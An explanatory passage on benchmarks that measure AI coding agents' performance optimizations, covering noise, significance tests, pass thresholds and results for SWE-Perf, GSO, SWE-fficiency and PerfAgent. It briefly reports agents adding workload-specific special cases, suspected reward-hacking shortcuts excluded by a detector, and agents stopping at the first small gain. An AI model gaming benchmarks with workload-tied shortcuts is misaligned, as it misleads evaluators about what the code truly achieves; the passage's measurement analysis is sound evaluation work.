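Writing workloads by hand is slow, so Ma and colleagues tested whether a model could do it. For each SWE-fficiency task, they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-range Google model, the human fix and the original versions of the files it changed. They asked for a script in the same format as the hand-written ones, with realistic data and a demanding use of the changed code. They then ran the model's workload and their own before and after applying the human fix. Because the fix was the same for both workloads, any difference in the measured gain came from the workloads.

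In 76% of cases, the human fix showed a larger gain on the hand-written workload than on the model's. It showed no significant speedup on 47% of the model's workloads, even though it had already sped up the hand-written workload for the same task.

Ma and colleagues call this a lower bound on what models can do, because they used a medium-capability model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and showed it only code. The human annotators could also read the pull request's discussion, which often included the developer's own timing script. Ma and colleagues expect the gap to narrow with better models. Today's leading models are well ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the gap may already be much smaller.

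The comparison also favours the human annotators because only their workloads were filtered for success. SWE-fficiency contains only tasks whose hand-written workload showed a significant speedup, so none of those workloads could fail. That final check removed 543 of 1,041 candidates, though not necessarily because of bad workloads, since some of the pull requests may have brought no real gain and others may have had unreliable tests. The model would probably have done better if it had been able to run each script and try again when it found no difference.

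A larger measured speedup doesn't always mean a better workload, because a script that runs only the repaired function will show a larger one than a realistic program in which that function takes up little of the running time. The 76% figure is therefore evidence that the hand-written workloads were better at detecting the human fix, but weaker evidence that they were closer to what users do.

The 47% figure is more troubling for suites that rely on model-written workloads. If the agents in PerfBench missed the improvement equally often and wrote one workload per task, a perfect set of 81 fixes would score only 53%. Their actual miss rate could be higher, because they have no human fix to look at, or lower, because they can run their workloads and revise them. Still, Gemini 2.5 Flash could see exactly which lines had changed, and nearly half the time it failed to write a program that those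 changes made measurably faster. That is hard to reconcile with Garg and colleagues' view that workloads are simple measuring tools.

### One function or the whole program

A microbenchmark is a workload that runs a single function or a small piece of code, while an end-to-end workload runs a complete job. The two can give very different figures for the same fix.

Suppose a function takes 5% of a program's total runtime and an agent makes it ten times as fast. If the program used to take 100 seconds, the function now takes 0.5 seconds instead of 5, and the total falls to 95.5 seconds. A microbenchmark shows a speedup of 10, but the program as a whole saves 4.5% of its runtime, a speedup of about 1.05. In general,

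share of total runtime saved = f × (1 − 1/s)

where f is the function's share of the original runtime and s is the function's own speedup. This relationship is known as Amdahl's law. However fast the function becomes, the program can never save more than f, here 5%.

PerfBench would count this fix as a success if the agent submitted the microbenchmark and the unit tests passed. Accelerate Bench would give it 4.5 points out of 100. In the shop, `returning` takes about 9 of the nightly report's 12 seconds. If the set version takes 2 milliseconds, it makes the function 4,500 times as fast but the report only about four times as fast.

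The function's share depends on where the timer starts. If a program spends 40 seconds loading data and 60 seconds calculating, halving the calculation time gives a speedup of 2 when the timer covers only the calculation. When the timer also covers loading, the speedup is 100 ÷ 70, or about 1.43. The share also changes as other parts of the program get faster. In QiboTN, another of Accelerate Bench's programs, Liu and colleagues found a change that gave a speedup of only 1.01 by itself but 6.4 once another change was in place. An agent that tested this change alone might well have discarded it.

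End-to-end time is the better measure for a finished application like the shop's nightly report, because someone is waiting for the whole job. For libraries such as NumPy and QRCoder, a microbenchmark is reasonable if its input resembles something users run. A function that takes 5% of the runtime in one program might take 80% in another, and the library's maintainers can't know every program that uses it.

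## Telling an improvement from measurement noise

A fix that cuts a program's runtime by 5% is hard to recognise, because the runtime of unchanged code can easily vary by that much from one run to the next. PerfBench's rule, read literally, counts any fall in the average as an improvement. Other benchmarks require a gain that is large compared with the noise, though they define "large" differently.

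### Where the noise comes from

The operating system shares the processor's cores among many programs, and it may pause a workload or move it to another core during a run. Each core keeps recently used data in a cache, a small store much faster than main memory. A run goes faster if its data are already in the cache, which depends on what ran before. Programs on the same machine also compete for memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can travel between memory and processor.

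*SWE-Opt* (Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues, 2026) is a suite of 102 performance fixes to the Python libraries pandas, scikit-learn and xarray. It distinguishes noise that changes from run to run from noise that affects a whole series of runs in the same way. Each workload is timed in several fresh containers, because the processor's state and the placement of data in memory can differ between containers. A hundred runs in one container would all share the same favorable or unfavorable placement, so their average could be very precise and still misleading.

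How much a fix improves performance can depend on the processor model, because models differ in clock speed, cache size and the instructions they support. For example, a fix that stores results in a large table may work well on a processor whose cache can hold the table but help little on one whose cache can't.

The runtimes of ordinary unit tests vary considerably from run to run. When He and colleagues timed tests for SWE-Perf, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) averaged about 11%.

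### The usual defences

The simplest way to reduce noise is to repeat the measurement. If the runs vary independently, four times as many runs halve the error of the average. The suite from He and colleagues runs each test 20 times. In SWE-fficiency the number depends on the workload: one for the library dask runs five times, while one that multiplies tiny NumPy arrays has 10,000 timings of 100 calls each. Sarıkayak and colleagues take between 5 and 12 samples, depending on the noise. They stop early once the 90% confidence interval for the average (a range that should contain the true average nine times out of ten) is narrower than 10% of the average. They also limit sampling to 30 seconds.

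The first run of a program is often slow because Python has to load libraries and compile code. He et al. therefore run three warm-up tests before timing. They also time the base code again whenever they evaluate a patch, so that both are timed under the same conditions.

To remove outliers, they find the quartiles of the 20 timings, which are the values that cut off the fastest and slowest quarters. The distance between the quartiles is the interquartile range. They discard any timing more than one interquartile range below the lower quartile or above the upper one. The printed formula has a minus sign in the upper limit, which must be a slip because it would discard about three quarters of the timings. The filter is strict enough to remove about 4% of timings that follow a bell curve, even when nothing has gone wrong.

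Outlier removal can also hide a real slowdown. Suppose a patch adds a cache that the program has to rebuild on every tenth call. Two of the 20 runs would be very slow, the filter would remove both, and the patch would look faster than it is.

Pinning reserves particular processor cores for a workload. Ma and colleagues pin each SWE-fficiency container to four virtual cores, each on a separate physical core, and give it 16 GB of memory from the bank closest to those cores. The background services that manage the containers run on other cores. Many tasks can then run at once on a 64-core machine with little interference, although they still share some hardware.

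### A 3% gain and a 30% gain

Imagine that two agents submit patches for the shop's nightly report, and the harness runs each version five times. The times, in seconds and sorted from fastest to slowest, are:

| Version | Five runs | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base code | 11.4, 11.7, 12.0, 12.3, 12.6 | 12.00 | 0.47 |
| Patch A | 11.0, 11.3, 11.6, 11.9, 12.4 | 11.64 | 0.54 |
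| Patch B | 7.9, 8.2, 8.4, 8.6, 8.9 | 8.40 | 0.38 |

Patch A cuts running time by 3% on average, and patch B cuts it by 30%. Every run of patch B is faster than every run of the base code, so noise is very unlikely to explain the speedup. Patch A's times overlap heavily with those of the base code, and its slowest run is slower than four of the five base runs.

The Mann-Whitney test measures this overlap by comparing every base run with every patched run, here 5 × 5 = 25 pairs, and counting the pairs in which the base run took longer. If the patch had no effect, the base run should take longer in about half the pairs. For patch A the count is 18. Two sets of five runs of identical code would give a count of 18 or more about 15% of the time, so the p-value is 0.15. For patch B the count is 25, which would happen by chance once in 252 experiments, a p-value of 0.004.

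The test uses only which run in each pair took longer. A run that took ten minutes because of some disturbance would badly distort an average, but it would affect the test no more than a run that took 13 seconds.

Patch A may still be a real improvement. Five runs are simply too few to show it.

### The minimum gain in SWE-Perf

A p-value indicates how easily chance could produce a difference, but not how large the real gain is. He and colleagues get a size out of the Mann-Whitney test by handicapping the base code. They shorten all its runtimes by 1%, then 2%, then 3%, and after each step they test whether the patched code is still significantly faster. Let A be the patched runtimes and B the base runtimes, after outlier removal. The minimum gain is

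```
δ = the largest x in 0, 0.01, 0.02, ... such that
    B × (1 − x) is still significantly longer than A   (p < 0.1)
```

The search stops at the first x that fails, and δ is 0 if the test fails even without a handicap.

For patch B, a handicap of 26% reduces the base times to 8.44, 8.66, 8.88, 9.10 and 9.32 seconds. The base run is still slower in 21 of the 25 pairs, for a p-value of about 0.05. At 27%, the count falls to 19 and the p-value rises to 0.11. The minimum gain is therefore 26%, a little less than the measured 30%. Patch A fails the significance test even without a handicap, so its minimum gain is 0.

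SWE-Perf includes a unit test only if the human fix has a minimum gain above 0.05 on it, which means at least 6% because the search moves in steps of one percentage point. The benchmark scores agents with the same calculation. A task's score is the average minimum gain over its tests, or 0 if the patch breaks a test. The minimum gain can't be negative, so a patch that makes the code slower also scores 0, the same as an empty patch.

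### How 102,241 pull requests became 140 tasks

To build SWE-Perf, He and colleagues collected 102,241 pull requests from the 12 repositories used in SWE-bench and kept the 19,797 that met their basic criteria, including resolving an issue. They ran the complete test suite three times before and three times after each change. A single version of xarray has over 220,000 tests on average, and running them can take more than an hour.

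SWE-Perf selected pull requests with tests that executed the changed code, passed both before and after the change, and ran at least 30% faster after it. It set the threshold at 30% because that is about 2.7 times the 11% measurement noise. This left 1,696 pull requests, of which 140 passed a stricter check with a warm-up, 20 runs and a minimum gain.

The second check removed 92% of the candidates, even though it required a much smaller gain. The most likely reason is that many of the 30% gains were measurement noise. Among hundreds of thousands of tests, some will look much faster in three runs by chance, and a search for the largest gains will pick out those tests.

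On the 140 tasks, the human fixes had an average minimum gain of 10.85%. Ten language models that received the relevant files in a single prompt gained between 0.41% (OpenAI's o1) and 1.76% (Claude Sonnet 4). With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent OpenHands reached 2.26% and Agentless, a system with a fixed sequence of steps, reached 0.41%. These models are now old, but the comparison would favor the human fixes even with newer ones, because the tasks are in the suite as a result of the human fix doing well in a particular set of timings. That selects for lucky timings of the human fixes but not of the agents' fixes.

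### The rules of SWE-fficiency, GSO and SWE-Opt

Ma and colleagues compare averages. Written out, their two-standard-deviation rule for keeping a task is

```
average before − average after > 2 × standard deviation after
```

Here "before" means the base code and "after" means the code with the human fix. The threshold rises with the noise. If the standard deviation of the patched runtimes is 5% of their average, the fix must save about 9% of the runtime, but if it is 0.5%, a saving of 1% is enough.

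The formula leaves out the noise in the base code's run times, which matters when there are few runs. Suppose four base runs take 12 seconds each and another program slows the fifth to 20. The average is 13.6 seconds. An empty patch that runs undisturbed in 12 seconds, give or take 0.1, would appear to save 1.6 seconds and would pass easily. A single slow run like this affects the Mann-Whitney test much less.

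GSO uses a fixed threshold. According to Chen and colleagues, the human fix must make the code at least 1.2 times as fast on each selected performance test, or 1.1 times as fast for tasks that would otherwise have too few tests. These speedups reduce runtime by 16.7% and 9.1%, respectively. A fixed threshold is easy to understand, but it is too lenient for a workload whose runtime varies by 20% between runs and needlessly strict for one that varies by 0.5%.

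Sarıkayak and colleagues ask two questions about every workload. They first check that the measurements are stable, meaning that the confidence intervals for both versions are narrow enough. Then they compute a signal-to-noise ratio:

```
signal-to-noise ratio = percentage change ÷ widest relative confidence interval
```

A relative confidence interval is the width of the 90% confidence interval divided by the average. The base code and the patched code each have two, one within containers and one between containers. The change counts as detectable if the ratio is at least 2.

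All four rules give the same answers for the shop's two patches:

| Suite | Requirement | Patch A (3%) | Patch B (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Perf | Minimum gain above 5% | 0%, fails | 26%, passes |
| SWE-fficiency | Saving above two standard deviations | 0.36 s against 1.08 s, fails | 3.6 s against 0.76 s, passes |
| GSO | Speedup of at least 1.2 | 1.03, fails | 1.43, passes |
| SWE-Opt | Signal-to-noise ratio of at least 2 | 0.4, fails | 4.5, passes |

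(The SWE-Opt figures assume a single container.)

SWE-fficiency and GSO use their noise rules to decide which human fixes become tasks. They then score an agent's patch by its measured speedup, without testing again for noise. SWE-Perf and SWE-Opt apply their rules to agents' patches as well.

This makes a visible difference in SWE-Opt, where Sarıkayak and colleagues ran three models in the coding agent OpenCode. The patches passed the correctness tests on 84% to 94% of tasks but detectably changed the runtime on only 15% to 18%. The human fixes detectably improved the runtime on 93%. On SWE-fficiency, 86% of the patches from GPT-5.2, one of the same three models, passed the tests and ran faster than the base code. Most of that gap probably isn't due to noise, since SWE-fficiency's agents can run the workload that will be used to score them and SWE-Opt's can't. But some of the 86% may be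 differences that would count as noise under a stricter rule.

### Replaying 740 human fixes

If a human fix really makes the code faster, it should do so again on another day and another computer. Chen and colleagues tested this for all 740 reference patches in GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency. They rented four types of machine from Google Cloud, each with 64 virtual cores and 256 GB of memory but a different processor. Google released these machines in 2019 (Intel), 2021 (AMD), 2024 (Intel) and 2025 (AMD). The researchers ran every task in three separate rounds on each machine, using the suite's own workloads, so every patch had 12 replays.

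The 12 replays were used to check whether the patch beat the base code every time, and whether it also met the suite's original rule every time.

| Suite | Tasks | Could run in all replays | Always faster than base | Always met original rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 98 | 91 | 39 (38%) |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 138 | 48 | 11 (8%) |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 498 | 470 | 411 (83%) |

Six tasks failed to run for reasons unrelated to timing, such as missing data or software. In one GSO task, the code relied on processor instructions that did not work on every machine.

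Requiring a fix to meet the rule in all 12 replays is strict. If the replays were independent, a fix that meets the rule in 95% of them would meet it in all 12 only 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion may exclude usable tasks. This matters most for GSO, where 91 fixes were always faster but only 39 always met the rule. A GSO task can have several performance tests, and it is excluded if the speedup on one test slips from 1.21 to 1.19 in a single replay. The 52 tasks whose fixes were always faster but didn't always meet the rule are not broken, since their fixes still work.

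The same excuse does not apply to SWE-Perf. Fewer than half of its fixes were faster than the base code in every replay. For 101 of the 138 tasks that ran, the median change over the 12 replays was between -5% and +5%. Even if only the median had to meet the 5% threshold, at most 37 tasks would qualify.

The 48 fixes that won all 12 replays seem to be real improvements. If a patch had no effect and a 50% chance of winning each replay, it would win all 12 only once in 4,096 tries on average.

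### Small signals in SWE-Perf

SWE-Perf's poor result might suggest that its measurements are unusually noisy. Chen and colleagues checked this by separating the size of each change from its variation across the 12 replays:

| Suite | Median change in runtime | Median standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| GSO | −54.20% | 3.81 percentage points |
| SWE-Perf | −0.03% | 1.41 percentage points |
| SWE-fficiency | −56.04% | 2.41 percentage points |

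SWE-Perf has the smallest variation of the three benchmarks, but that variation is about 43 times as large as its typical change. In GSO, the typical change is about 14 times as large as the variation. A shift of one or two points can easily make a saving of 0.03% look like a slowdown, but it makes no difference to a fix that saves 54% of the runtime.

The 1.41 points probably make SWE-Perf look steadier than it is. The figures for the other two suites come from measured speedups, but SWE-Perf's comes from its own score, the minimum gain. That score is 0 whenever the test finds no significant difference, so replays with quite different timings can all score 0. The raw timings may well vary more, though a score that stays at 0 is still a sign that there is little gain to find.

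The gains became this small even though every test in SWE-Perf had to show a minimum gain of at least 6% to be included. To explain this, Chen and colleagues point to the use of ordinary unit tests and the low threshold of 5%. The unit tests are short. They run for an average of 0.28 seconds, and much of that time may be setup.

Selection is another plausible cause. He et al. started this last check with 1,696 candidates and kept the 140 with the best results. Twenty runs protect against noise that changes from run to run, but not against a disturbance or a favorable memory layout that lasts through all 20. Some fixes could have been selected because of such an effect and then shown no improvement when measured again.

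The gains may instead have been real on the original computers, two Linux machines with 256 logical cores each, and disappeared on different hardware. The replay can't separate this from luck, because none of its four machine types was the original one. Repeating the measurements on the original computers would show which explanation is right. If the gains came back, SWE-Perf's tasks would be valid but tied to particular hardware; if not, many would have no real gain to aim for.

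### Does a human reference cancel the noise?

Shetty and colleagues argue that GSO's results don't depend much on the machine, because the harness compares the agent's patch with the human fix on the same computer. A processor twice as fast halves both runtimes and leaves their ratio unchanged. They timed agents' patches on three machines with 16, 32 and 64 cores. The speedups over the base code differed considerably between machines, but the success rate did not change.

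The argument is sound for overall speed but weaker when a machine affects the two patches differently. Suppose the human fix takes 5 seconds on each of two machines. The agent's patch, which relies on a large table, takes 5.1 seconds on the machine with the larger cache and 5.5 on the other. The agent reaches 98% of human performance on the machine with the larger cache and 91% on the other, so it passes GSO's 95% threshold only on the former.

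Dividing by a reference runtime also adds noise, because that runtime is noisy too. If each runtime has a standard deviation of 3%, the ratio of two independent runtimes has a standard deviation of about 4.2%. For a patch exactly as fast as the human fix, the ratio would then fall below 95% about one time in eight.

The evidence from the three machines is also limited. In those experiments the best agent solved fewer than 5% of the tasks in a single attempt and only about 15% with ten attempts. Most patches were far below the threshold on any machine, so switching machines could hardly change the success rate. By April 2026 the best submission that Chen and colleagues examined had reached 41%. With stronger agents, more patches are likely to land close to the threshold, where a small shift changes whether they pass.

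Chen and colleagues did not test the claim directly, since they replayed the human fixes and not the agents' patches. But their figures suggest how much the reference varies. A typical GSO fix cuts runtime to 46% of the original, and a variation of 3.8 percentage points is about 8% of that, more than GSO's 5% margin. If the agent's patch uses the same technique as the human fix, their runtimes will probably rise and fall together, so the ratio will stay about the same. There is no reason to expect this if the techniques differ.

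Using the same type of machine every time is safer. Both GSO and SWE-fficiency used Google's n2-standard-64 for their published results. On this machine type, Ma and colleagues evaluated SWE-fficiency's human fixes three times and got overall scores of 1.000, 0.9986 and 1.0026, where 1 means equal to the human fix. The scores of three agents were similarly stable. This is good evidence that the overall score is repeatable on one type of machine. It is weaker evidence for any single task, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel across 498 tasks. It also doesn't show whether an agent would write the same patch twice.

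### Statistical significance and practical size

More runs can make almost any difference statistically significant. If the harness ran patch A and the base code 200 times each, and each kept its average and spread, the Mann-Whitney test would leave practically no doubt that the patch was faster. The shop would still save only 0.36 seconds a night, which nobody would notice.

The four rules would no longer agree about this patch. Its minimum gain would rise to about 2%, but that would still be too low for SWE-Perf, as would its speedup of 1.03 for GSO. It would also fail SWE-fficiency's rule, because more runs don't reduce the standard deviation of the individual runs. Only SWE-Opt would count the patch as a detectable improvement, because its confidence intervals would shrink to roughly 1% of the average, though in practice the suite stops well before 200 samples.

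He and colleagues use a significance test to check whether a gain could be due to chance, and a separate 5% threshold to remove gains that are real but, in their view, too small to matter. Any such threshold is a judgement about how the code will be used. A 3% saving is worthless for the shop's report, but it could be worth a lot in a library that thousands of servers run all day.

A failed significance test doesn't prove that a patch has no effect. With only two runs of each version, the lowest p-value the Mann-Whitney test can give is 1 in 6 (about 0.17), so Patch B would fail SWE-Perf's p < 0.1 requirement despite saving 30%, as would any other patch. Sarıkayak and colleagues label a task "not measurable" if too few of its workloads are stable and "no signal" if none shows a detectable change, and they count regressions separately. PerfBench has only success and failure, so it has to count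 an inconclusive measurement as one or the other.

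## How large an improvement counts as success

A patch whose gain is well above the noise may still leave most of the slow code in place. PerfBench accepts such a patch because it counts any improvement as success. GSO sets a pass mark relative to the human fix. SWE-fficiency has no pass mark, and its score rises with the agent's speedup.

### One patch under three standards

Suppose the shop's monthly stock count takes 60 seconds. The shop's developers rewrote it to finish in 12 seconds, a speedup of 5. An agent that starts from the old code gets it down to 50 seconds, a speedup of 1.2. The table compares this patch with four others the agent might have submitted, assuming they all pass the tests and the timings are exact. SR, the speedup ratio, is the agent's speedup divided by the developers' speedup.

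| Patch | Runtime | Speedup | Any gain | At least 95% of human speedup | SR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty patch | 60 s | 1 | Fails | Fails | 0.20 |
| The agent's patch | 50 s | 1.2 | Passes | Fails | 0.24 |
| Slightly slower than the human fix | 13 s | 4.6 | Passes | Fails | 0.92 |
| Equal to the human fix | 12 s | 5 | Passes | Passes | 1.00 |
| Twice as fast as the human fix | 6 s | 10 | Passes | Passes | 2.00 |

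If any gain counts as success, a patch that runs in 50 seconds scores the same as one that runs in 6. The 95% rule sets the limit at 12 ÷ 0.95, or about 12.6 seconds, so a patch that saves 47 seconds fails just like an empty one, even though the developers' fix saves only 48. The speedup ratio gives all five patches different scores, but an empty patch already gets 0.20. The agent's patch that saves ten seconds gets 0.24, only 0.04 more.

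### How GSO's tasks came about

GSO's 102 tasks come from changes that developers had already made to ten open-source projects. Shetty and colleagues collected them in three steps:

1. A language model, together with simple rules about the edited code, searched each project's history for commits that seemed to improve performance. For each commit, the researchers gathered the related issues and pull requests and the functions through which users reach the changed code.
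2. A language model used this material to write performance tests. Each test times a realistic job and checks that the code gives the same result before and after the commit. One test for NumPy takes a book from Project Gutenberg, adds 1,000 random strings and times three rounds of text replacement. The researchers ran the tests on both versions and kept commits that were significantly faster on several of them.
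3. The researchers reviewed the remaining candidates by hand. They removed tasks with weak tests or results that they could not reproduce, and tasks in which a trivial trick, such as storing the answers to earlier calls, matched the human fix.

The 102 tasks were also chosen for large and varied changes. The median human fix edits 108 lines, compared with 6 in SWE-bench Verified, and about 60% of the tasks need changes outside Python, often in C. Seventy of the tasks come from NumPy and pandas.

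The agent receives the repository, the build commands and one of the performance tests, and has three hours to work. The harness then runs all the tests for the task. The patch succeeds if

```
runtime with the human fix ÷ runtime with the agent's patch ≥ p, and
every correctness check passes
```

With a single workload, the ratio in the first line equals the speedup ratio because the base runtime cancels out. GSO uses the harmonic mean of the ratios when there are several workloads. The default value of p is 0.95. The main score, Opt@1, is the percentage of tasks an agent solves in a single attempt.

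A threshold of 0.95 lets the agent's version take up to 5.3% longer than the human one. The share of the developers' runtime saving that an agent needs to pass depends on the human speedup. If that speedup is 1.2, an agent can pass with 1.14, which saves 12.3% of the runtime, about three quarters of the developers' 16.7%. For the stock count, where the human speedup is 5, the agent needs almost 99% of the developers' saving.

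### Results at different thresholds

On the GSO leaderboard, the researchers call p "a knob for difficulty". At p = 0, a patch only has to be correct. In the original experiments of May 2025, Claude 4 passed about 70% of the tasks at this setting and OpenAI's o4-mini passed 45%. At p = 0.95, none of the six models reached 5%, and GPT-4o solved no tasks. So Claude 4 produced a correct patch that fell short of human speed on about two thirds of all tasks.

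An empty patch passes when p is 0, so that setting is not equivalent to the "any gain" standard. An empty patch can also pass at quite high thresholds, because its speedup ratio is 1 divided by the human speedup. *PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a median human speedup of 2.43 in GSO, so at p = 0.4 an empty patch would pass on roughly half the tasks. Results at low values of p therefore mostly show how often agents avoid breaking the program.

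Deng and colleagues measured how often agents achieve a worthwhile gain by counting the patches that made the code at least 1.2 times as fast as the base code. OpenHands with GPT-5.1 produced a correct patch on 88% of GSO tasks and reached a speedup of 1.2 on 46%, but it reached 95% of human performance, which GSO requires for success, on only 21%. More than half of the tasks where the agent made a clear improvement therefore counted as failures on GSO.

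Part of the difficulty in 2025 was carrying out an optimization rather than thinking of one. When Shetty and colleagues gave o4-mini written plans based on the human fixes, including which files to change and how, it solved only 5.7% of the tasks in one attempt. With ten attempts and no plan, it solved 21% of the tasks whose human fix was entirely in Python but 4% of the others.

Scores have risen quickly since then. OpenAI's o3 led in the summer of 2025, according to an update from GSO (2025). The winter update from GSO named Claude Opus 4.5 as the first model to reach 25%. It also described newer models as quicker to try things out and more likely to consider alternatives before committing to a change. In results that Shetty and colleagues had released by July 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 44.1% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 40.2%. Both companies have released stronger models since, so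 the best agents at the end of 2026 can probably do better. (A separate leaderboard column excludes suspected shortcuts, using a detector that Shetty and Jain (2025), in *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them*, introduced.)

### A ratio without a pass mark

SWE-fficiency uses the speedup ratio as each task's score, dividing the patch's speedup by the human speedup. A patch that breaks a test gets the same score as an empty patch, which is 1 divided by the human speedup. No task can score below 0.001. Human speedups go up to about 249,000, so without this floor a single failure on such a task could greatly lower an average.

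Ma and colleagues chose a ratio because they expect percentages of solved tasks to cluster near 0% while agents are weak and near 100% once they are strong. A ratio can keep rising after agents overtake the human developers, so the suite stays useful for longer.

Their results don't support the first half of this argument. The share of patches that were correct and faster than the human fix ranged from 8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 52% for GPT-5.2, a range wide enough to tell models apart. The second half is stronger, because once two agents match the human fix on every task, GSO's rule can't show which writes faster code, although raising p above 1 would help.

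The same results show that the choice of pass mark can change which model ranks higher. Claude Opus 4.5 leads GPT-5.2 by 90% of tasks to 86% when any speedup counts as success, but trails it by 43% to 52% when the fix must beat the human one. Scoring by ratio avoids having to choose a pass mark, but the ranking then depends on how the suite averages the ratios across tasks.

A useful patch can also have a low ratio. In one pandas task, the developers sped up a comparison of data columns by a factor of 20.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a shortcut for columns with no missing values and reached a speedup of 2.3. Many users would be glad of that speedup, but the patch scores only 0.11, compared with 0.05 for an empty patch.

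### For and against a human target

Shetty and colleagues compare agents with human developers because tasks start from very different levels of performance. The human fix shows that at least this much improvement was possible in the actual repository, with a change the maintainers accepted. A score such as "as fast as the developers' own version" is also easier to understand than a raw speedup.

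However, developers have limited time, and their fix may be weak. An agent can then match it and still miss easy gains. In a GSO task on the image library Pillow, counting the pages of a TIFF file was slow because the program loaded them one by one. The developer added a simple check. o4-mini instead wrote code that jumps from one page's header to the next without decoding the images, so the work grows in proportion to the number of pages instead of its square. In a SWE-fficiency task, the developers made converting a pandas column to a dictionary 1.38 times as fast, while GPT-5 mini made it 1.98 times as fast, an SR of about 1.43.

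Good libraries can also have room for large speedups. Woolf (2026), in *Writing Rust code that's faster than state-of-the-art libraries*, repeatedly asked agents to speed up Rust programs. With suitable constraints, the agents wrote code that was 2 to 20 times as fast as the best existing libraries, depending on the field. These are one programmer's measurements on problems he chose, so they don't show how much faster a typical library could be, but they are evidence against treating existing expert code as the upper limit on speed.

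Developers may also stop early for good reasons. Ma and colleagues found that agents often replaced library functions globally or added special cases tied to the workload, while the human fixes were more contained and easier to maintain. Maintainers might therefore prefer the human fix even when the agent's code runs faster (an SR above 1).

A target based on the developers' speedup would not suit PerfBench as it stands, because the agent chooses the workload. If the agent timed a part of the program that the developers' fix didn't affect, the developers' speedup would be about 1, and almost any improvement would exceed it.

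### The best of ten submissions

Chen and colleagues looked at what public submissions to GSO and SWE-fficiency had achieved between them. They used only the 450 tasks whose human fixes had met the original rule in all 12 replays. For each task they examined ten submissions, all from OpenHands with different models, and recorded the best result:

- On all 450 tasks, at least one submission passed the tests.
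- On 449, at least one correct patch was faster than the base code.
- On 384 (85%), at least one correct patch matched or beat the human fix.

For this group of submissions, then, the "any gain" standard leaves only one task unsolved, while the human target leaves 66.

The best of these submissions had an official GSO score of 41%, so the experiment doesn't show that a single agent can match the human developers on 85% of tasks. Someone who runs one agent once gets one patch, not the best of ten. Taking the best of ten also makes close cases look better than they are. If ten patches were exactly as fast as the human fix, about half would measure faster because of noise, and at least one would almost certainly appear to match it.

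On 65 of the remaining 66 tasks, the best correct patch was faster than the base code. The median speedup was 85% of the human speedup on GSO and 88% on SWE-fficiency. In 27 of the 57 SWE-fficiency tasks, the best patch reached between 90% and 100% of the human speedup, which may be close enough for most users. Nine patches reached less than half.

Chen and colleagues examined whether the agents had chosen the wrong kind of optimization. They used GPT-5.5 to sort the patches into categories such as algorithms, memory and program structure, and checked a sample against the code. In 32 of the 66 tasks, the best patch was in the same category as the human fix but was still slower. These patches achieved a median of 90% of the human speedup, compared with 81% for patches that used a different kind of optimization. The categories are broad, so two patches in the same one can differ a lot. Still,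 the result suggests that agents often had a suitable idea but did not take it far enough.

Chen and colleagues conclude that future suites may need stronger targets. An obvious candidate is the fastest correct patch submitted so far, if someone first checks that it is a real optimization. The target would rise as agents improved, but scores from different years would no longer be comparable.

### Agents that stop at the first gain

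Agents often stop long before they run out of time or steps. In SWE-fficiency, Ma and colleagues allowed up to 100 actions per task, such as editing a file or running a script. Agents typically stopped after 30 to 50 actions when their patch fell short of the human fix, and usually even sooner when it beat the human fix. Ma and colleagues call this "satisficing", meaning the agent accepts the first measurable speedup instead of searching for a larger one.

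Shetty and colleagues saw the same behaviour in GSO, where 75% of runs ended before 100 steps even with a limit of 200 or more, so raising the limit helped little. A single run of up to 400 steps solved 2% of the tasks with o4-mini and 5% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When each model had eight separate runs of up to 50 steps, at least one run succeeded on 9% and 12% of the tasks, respectively.

GSO's instructions may be one reason agents stop at small speedups. The prompt ends with an instruction to rerun the script and "confirm that performance has improved", but doesn't mention the human speedup or the 95% threshold. An agent that stops at a speedup of 1.2 has followed these instructions, even though it fails the task. Under PerfBench's rule, continuing would earn the agent no extra credit, and each further edit could break a test.

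It is hard to tell whether an agent stopped too early or looked in the wrong place. Ma and colleagues report that over 68% of the improvement humans achieved came from functions the agents never edited. Some agents may have stopped because they saw nothing else to improve.

To address both problems, Deng and colleagues built PerfAgent, a control program that runs around an existing agent. Before the agent starts, PerfAgent runs a profiler, which records where a program spends its time, and gives the agent a short summary. When the agent submits a patch, PerfAgent rebuilds the repository, runs the tests that the change could affect and measures the speedup. It then sends the agent the results and a new profile, and prompts it to continue. After at most five submissions, PerfAgent keeps the fastest correct patch.

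They tested it with GPT-5.1 on GSO and on SWE-fficiency-Lite, a random sample of 100 SWE-fficiency tasks:

| Suite | Agent | Correct | At least 1.2 times as fast as base | At least 95% of human speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | OpenHands | 88.2% | 46.1% | 20.6% |
| GSO | PerfAgent | 96.1% | 77.5% | 44.1% |
| SWE-fficiency-Lite | OpenHands | 82% | 47% | 27% |
| SWE-fficiency-Lite | PerfAgent | 90% | 83% | 75% |

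Excluding suspected shortcuts lowers the figures in the last column slightly, to 19.6% and 39.2% on GSO and to 26% and 74% on SWE-fficiency-Lite. PerfAgent's advantage depends on the pass mark. On SWE-fficiency-Lite, its success rate is 1.8 times OpenHands's at the lower mark and 2.8 times at the higher one. Counting any clear gain as success would have hidden much of the benefit of continuing to optimize.

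One GSO task, replacing text in NumPy arrays, shows how much an agent can gain by continuing after its first improvement. The first submission had a speedup of 1.40, which would be a success if any gain counted. The second reached 2.36. The profile showed that the code still spent a lot of time handling the array's elements one at a time, so the agent wrote a dedicated routine in C, and the third submission reached 5.56. The fourth reached 5.87 and the fifth 5.85, so PerfAgent kept the fourth.

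Deng and colleagues also tested a version that only measured the speedup and asked the agent to continue, without profiles or test results. With shortcuts excluded, it solved 29.4% of GSO tasks, which is half of the improvement from 19.6% to 39.2%. Some of the difference could come from the base agent, because PerfAgent runs on a different one, Mini-SWE-Agent. Within PerfAgent, the average speedup on GSO rose from 2.5 at the first submission to 6.4 at the fifth. Over the same rounds, the number of tasks with build errors or failing tests fell from 53 to 5, so the agent used the extra rounds to repair its code as well as to optimize it further.

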